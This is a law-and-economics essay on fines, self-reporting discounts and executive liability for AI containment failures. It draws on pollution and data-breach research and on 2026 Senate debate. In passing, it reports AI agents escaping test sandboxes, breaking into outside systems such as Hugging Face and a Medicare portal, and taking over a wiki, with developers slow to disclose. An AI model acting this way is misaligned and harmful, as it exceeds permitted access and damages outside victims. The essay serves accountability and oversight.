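Becker cites work by Smigel and Ehrlich on seven serious crimes across the American states. Both the likelihood of conviction and the severity of punishment reduced crime, and likelihood usually had the greater effect. This would favour spending on detection before raising the maximum fine. But a company with a legal department is not much like a burglar or car thief, and the findings are correlations between states, which also differ in other ways.

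Pollution is a closer comparison to AI containment. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations statewide by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the improvement came from the regulator's tougher reputation, which affected mills it hadn't fined. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

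That is good evidence that companies respond to fines, even fines imposed on other companies. Fines would probably have less effect on containment, though. Mills have to measure their discharges and report them regularly, so a regulator can find most violations in the reports, whereas the only clear trace of an agent's break-in may be in a developer's transcripts. Mill managers also know more about reducing discharges than anyone knows about making a sandbox escape-proof.

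Data security is the most similar field, but the better evidence there concerns disclosure laws rather than fines. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, found that state laws requiring companies to tell people about breaches reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6% on average. This modest reduction doesn't show that companies improved their security, because people who received a warning could have protected themselves by closing an account.

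The final fine for a data breach can be far smaller than the amount first announced. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator said it intended to fine British Airways £183 million over a breach of its customers' data, but the fine it imposed the next year was £20 million. A company that expects such reductions will plan for the smaller figure. The evidence doesn't establish how much more a developer would spend on containment if it faced a large fine, though the pollution evidence suggests it would spend at least somewhat more.

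### A discount for companies that report themselves

The $400 million fine gives the developer a strong reason to hide a failure. In their 1994 article *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell propose lower fines for those who report themselves. In the example, a developer that conceals a failure has a 50% chance of paying $400 million, an expected fine of $200 million. If the fine for a reported failure were also $200 million, concealment would save the developer nothing on average, and a slightly lower fine would make reporting the better choice.

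The discount doesn't weaken the incentive to prevent failures. If a failure has a 10% chance of happening each year and always leads to a $200 million bill, preventing it is worth $20 million a year, the same as without the discount. The state also spends less on finding failures, and the developer faces a known bill instead of an uncertain one.

In practice the discount has to be somewhat larger, because a report also helps victims sue. Suppose a failure would lead to $50 million in damages once it became public. Concealment then costs 50% of $450 million on average, or $225 million. A developer that reports will owe the $50 million for certain, so its fine can't exceed $175 million.

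Companies disclosed a good deal in 2026 without any such discount. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reporting break-ins by their own models. Anthropic noticed its three only when it looked for them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. Nobody outside the company seems to have been close to finding them.

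The theory works for failures that a company already knows about, but the Anthropic case shows that it may not work for those the company would have to search for. Suppose outsiders would discover only 10% of the failures that a developer has missed. A developer that doesn't look for them would pay an average of $40 million per failure (10% of $400 million), while one that looks would pay $200 million for each failure it finds and reports. Under those assumptions, a fine meant to encourage honesty would have penalized Anthropic for searching 141,006 transcripts.

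Cutting the reporting fine to $40 million would remove that penalty but also leave the developer with much less reason to prevent the failure. It seems better for the law to require developers to keep their transcripts and search them for contact with outside systems, and to fine them separately if they don't. An inspector can check whether a search took place far more easily than whether an agent escaped. The US Environmental Protection Agency rewards searching instead. It waives the punitive part of a penalty for violations that a company finds through a systematic audit and reports within 21 days, though it can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

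Voluntary reporting has been uneven. OpenAI didn't make public its agents' takeover of DseWiki until outsiders had found it. Thinkable Review reports that OpenAI told Australia on 10 September that an agent had accessed a Medicare statistics portal in June, though it is unclear whether the agent hacked the portal or only read published information. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" of the Hugging Face incident, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI faced no large fine for containment failures at the time, so fear of fines can't explain the delays. Only companies that report promptly, tell the victim as well as the regulator, and hand over their records should get a discount on fines.

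### What should set off a penalty

A fine could apply when a company lacks a required safeguard, when its agent accesses a system without permission, or only when the agent does harm. Each rule would fine some companies that don't deserve it and miss some that do.

| The penalty applies when | Whom it punishes wrongly | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A required safeguard is missing | A company whose unusual design works just as well; a low-risk company under a standard meant for riskier ones | A company with everything on the list and a way out that nobody listed, like OpenAI's package mirror |
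| An agent reaches an unauthorised system | A company whose well-built, closely watched sandbox fails through an unknown flaw | A careless company that has been lucky so far; one whose agents misuse a site open to everyone, like DseWiki |
| An agent causes harm | A careful company whose agent happens to hit a fragile server | A company whose agents break in and copy files without measurable loss; one whose victim hasn't noticed |

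Shavell (2012) compares regulation, which officials usually enforce whether or not anything has gone wrong, with negligence, which courts examine only after harm. The negligence rule costs less to enforce because there are fewer cases, and courts can study each one in more detail. This is a strong argument for waiting until harm occurs in ordinary accidents, but a weak one in disasters, because the court acts only after the harm is done and the company may not be able to pay for it.

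Of these penalties, only the one for missing safeguards can apply to a company that has not yet harmed anyone. It should probably cover only a few precautions that engineers agree are valuable. The longer the list, the more often the penalty will fall on a company that chose a different design that works.

An agent reaching a system without authorisation is the best trigger for a report and an investigation. Investigators can establish this from logs without valuing the harm in money, and this trigger would have covered all the main break-ins of 2026. The law would need to define unauthorised access narrowly, for instance as getting past an access control or using somebody else's credential. Otherwise a website could make any breach of its terms of use grounds for a fine, much as Amazon tried to use hacking law against Perplexity. The wiki edits would need a separate rule.

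How much the company pays could then depend on what the investigation finds. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face breach, proposes holding companies liable without proof of fault. This rule is simple and suits compensation, because an outsider shouldn't have to bear the cost of a company's bad luck. But fining a company $400 million when it has already taken every reasonable precaution won't help it find another, and may only persuade it to stop testing. It would be reasonable to make the company compensate the victim and pay for the investigation, and to keep the large fine for missing safeguards, ignored warnings or concealment.

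### Penalties for executives

Judith Simon, a professor of IT ethics in Hamburg, thinks fining companies won't work. According to the Austrian newspaper Heute, she says fines don't really deter companies with record revenues or people as rich as Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. At a press briefing on self-improving AI, she proposed prison sentences for the heads of AI companies whose systems cause damage, which she called the only way she could see to make people think about the consequences of their technology (t3n, *Schäden durch KI-Agenten*, 2026). Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the South African research firm World Wide Worx, also wants jail time and compares AI companies that police themselves to a wolf guarding a henhouse (Mawson, *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, 2026).

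Economists would question the part about wealth. *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (Friedman, 1981) starts from the usual result that the expected punishment should equal the damage done, whoever the offender is. A rich company that skimps on containment saves the same $20 million as a poorer one, and a fine above $400 million makes skimping unprofitable for both. Friedman then shows that the usual result is a special case, because the right punishment also depends on what it costs to deter one more offence, and may be higher or lower than the damage. So there can be reasons to treat rich offenders differently, but wealth alone is not a sufficient reason.

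Simon's stronger argument is that fining a company may not deter the people who run it. Shareholders pay most of a corporate fine. By the time it is imposed, the executive who decided to restart a test may have collected a bonus for releasing the model on time or moved to another company. Raising a fine beyond what a company can pay also adds no deterrence, and an AI developer in a race may care more about getting ahead than about next year's finances.

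Becker points out that imprisonment uses up public money and the prisoner's working life, while a fine is mostly a transfer from the offender to everyone else. Before imprisoning an executive, courts would also want proof of what that executive knew, and executives could respond by arranging not to know. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage had not heard about the agents' message board, so a law that punished only executives who knew would have rewarded their ignorance.

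One way round this is to make a named executive responsible for finding out whether containment is adequate. Before each high-risk test, the executive would sign a statement that staff had checked the sandbox, that somebody had authority to stop the run, and that no earlier warning was unresolved. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. An executive who signed a containment statement negligently could lose a bonus or the job, while prison would be reserved for those who lied. This would put personal pressure on the executives responsible without treating every sandbox failure as a crime.

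### The political argument

Hawley bases his case for penalties on the idea that an agent is a product. If a company makes it recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, he told the September hearing, the people who made it should be responsible (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)). He also predicted that AI companies would pay more attention to how they develop and train agents if they knew they would be liable, MeriTalk reported. This is Becker's argument, and the evidence from the paper mills supports it. But the prediction holds only if the penalty is large enough and likely enough, and calling an agent a product doesn't determine either. The product comparison also fits an agent on sale better than one that got out during a test.

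Thinkable Review would go further and rely on general law instead of specialist regulators. It argues that politicians don't need to know whether better training or a better sandbox would stop break-ins, as long as they make the right people liable and leave them to solve the problem. If small changes would prevent these incidents, it says, the heads of AI companies "ought to risk ruin" for not making them. It also argues that a specialist regime would let the largest companies and their advisers write rules that shut out competitors and openly available models, and that smaller countries would have little say in it.

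This approach has a lot in its favor, because it uses what companies know about their own systems and doesn't fix today's techniques in law. Hawley shares some of the suspicion, and has rejected both an antitrust exemption for AI companies and a role for them in writing their own regulations. The problem is detection. In July or August, Australia couldn't have applied its hacking laws to the Medicare incident because it didn't yet know about it. General law needs a body that can require logs and reports, even if that body has no power to choose a company's sandbox.

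The most serious objection to penalties is that developers would test less. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) discusses the general problem of activity levels, meaning how much people engage in a risky activity, as distinct from how carefully they do it. In the worked example, a developer with good containment still has a 5% yearly chance of failure. A $200 million fine for a reported failure, charged regardless of fault, would cost it $10 million a year on average. If the tests were worth $8 million a year to the company, it would stop testing, even though the public might have gained much more from learning what the model could do.

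Limiting large fines to companies at fault removes most of the disincentive to test for careful developers. Fining failures in deployment as well would help, because a developer that skipped its tests would then be more likely to be fined later. Some reduction in testing may also be good, since a developer that can't run a hacking test without putting strangers in serious danger should postpone it until it can.

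Fines give small companies less incentive to spend on containment. A start-up worth $30 million can't pay a $400 million fine, so it would lose at most $30 million. At the 5% rate in the example, that makes only $1.5 million a year worth spending on containment. Even a fine that destroyed the company would not justify spending the $20 million. Basing fines on turnover would be fairer, but it would weaken the incentive further.

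In this case, Shavell's model favours safety rules that apply in advance. The rules could require a small company that lets an agent attack practice targets to show an inspector that it has taken a few inexpensive precautions, or to rent a sandbox from a supplier that has already passed inspection. A company whose agents summarise documents wouldn't have to do either. The costs would still fall harder on small companies, but an agent that erases a hospital's records does the same harm whatever the size of its developer.

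Republican senators at the hearing mostly worried about China. Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind, and Rick Scott made a similar point. Representative Mike Lawler has argued that if America slows down while others don't, "we get someone else's AI" (IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026)). But he was arguing against a pause, while promoting his own bill on standards for controlling agents.

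Unlike a pause, a fine for break-ins lets a developer work as fast as it likes if it contains its agents. Whether the fine slows anyone down depends on how burdensome good containment is. OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more computing, which is a real burden in a close race. But uncontained agents cause delays too, and many of the victims of break-ins are American companies. A regulator could reduce American developers' disadvantage by applying the same rules to foreign developers that sell in the United States, but it couldn't do much about tests in China.

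The White House would rather rely on commitments. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and it makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Voluntary standards can be adopted sooner than a statute, and companies can revise them when the technology changes. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that the companies could simply stop being morally bound, Krishnan reported. Liability has some support even within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds developers responsible for their products and would not accept "a bunch of agents" as an excuse from OpenAI, according to Thinkable Review.

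A public promise can acquire some legal force. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could be a basis for holding companies to account. A developer might violate that ban by advertising an audited sandbox it didn't have. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.
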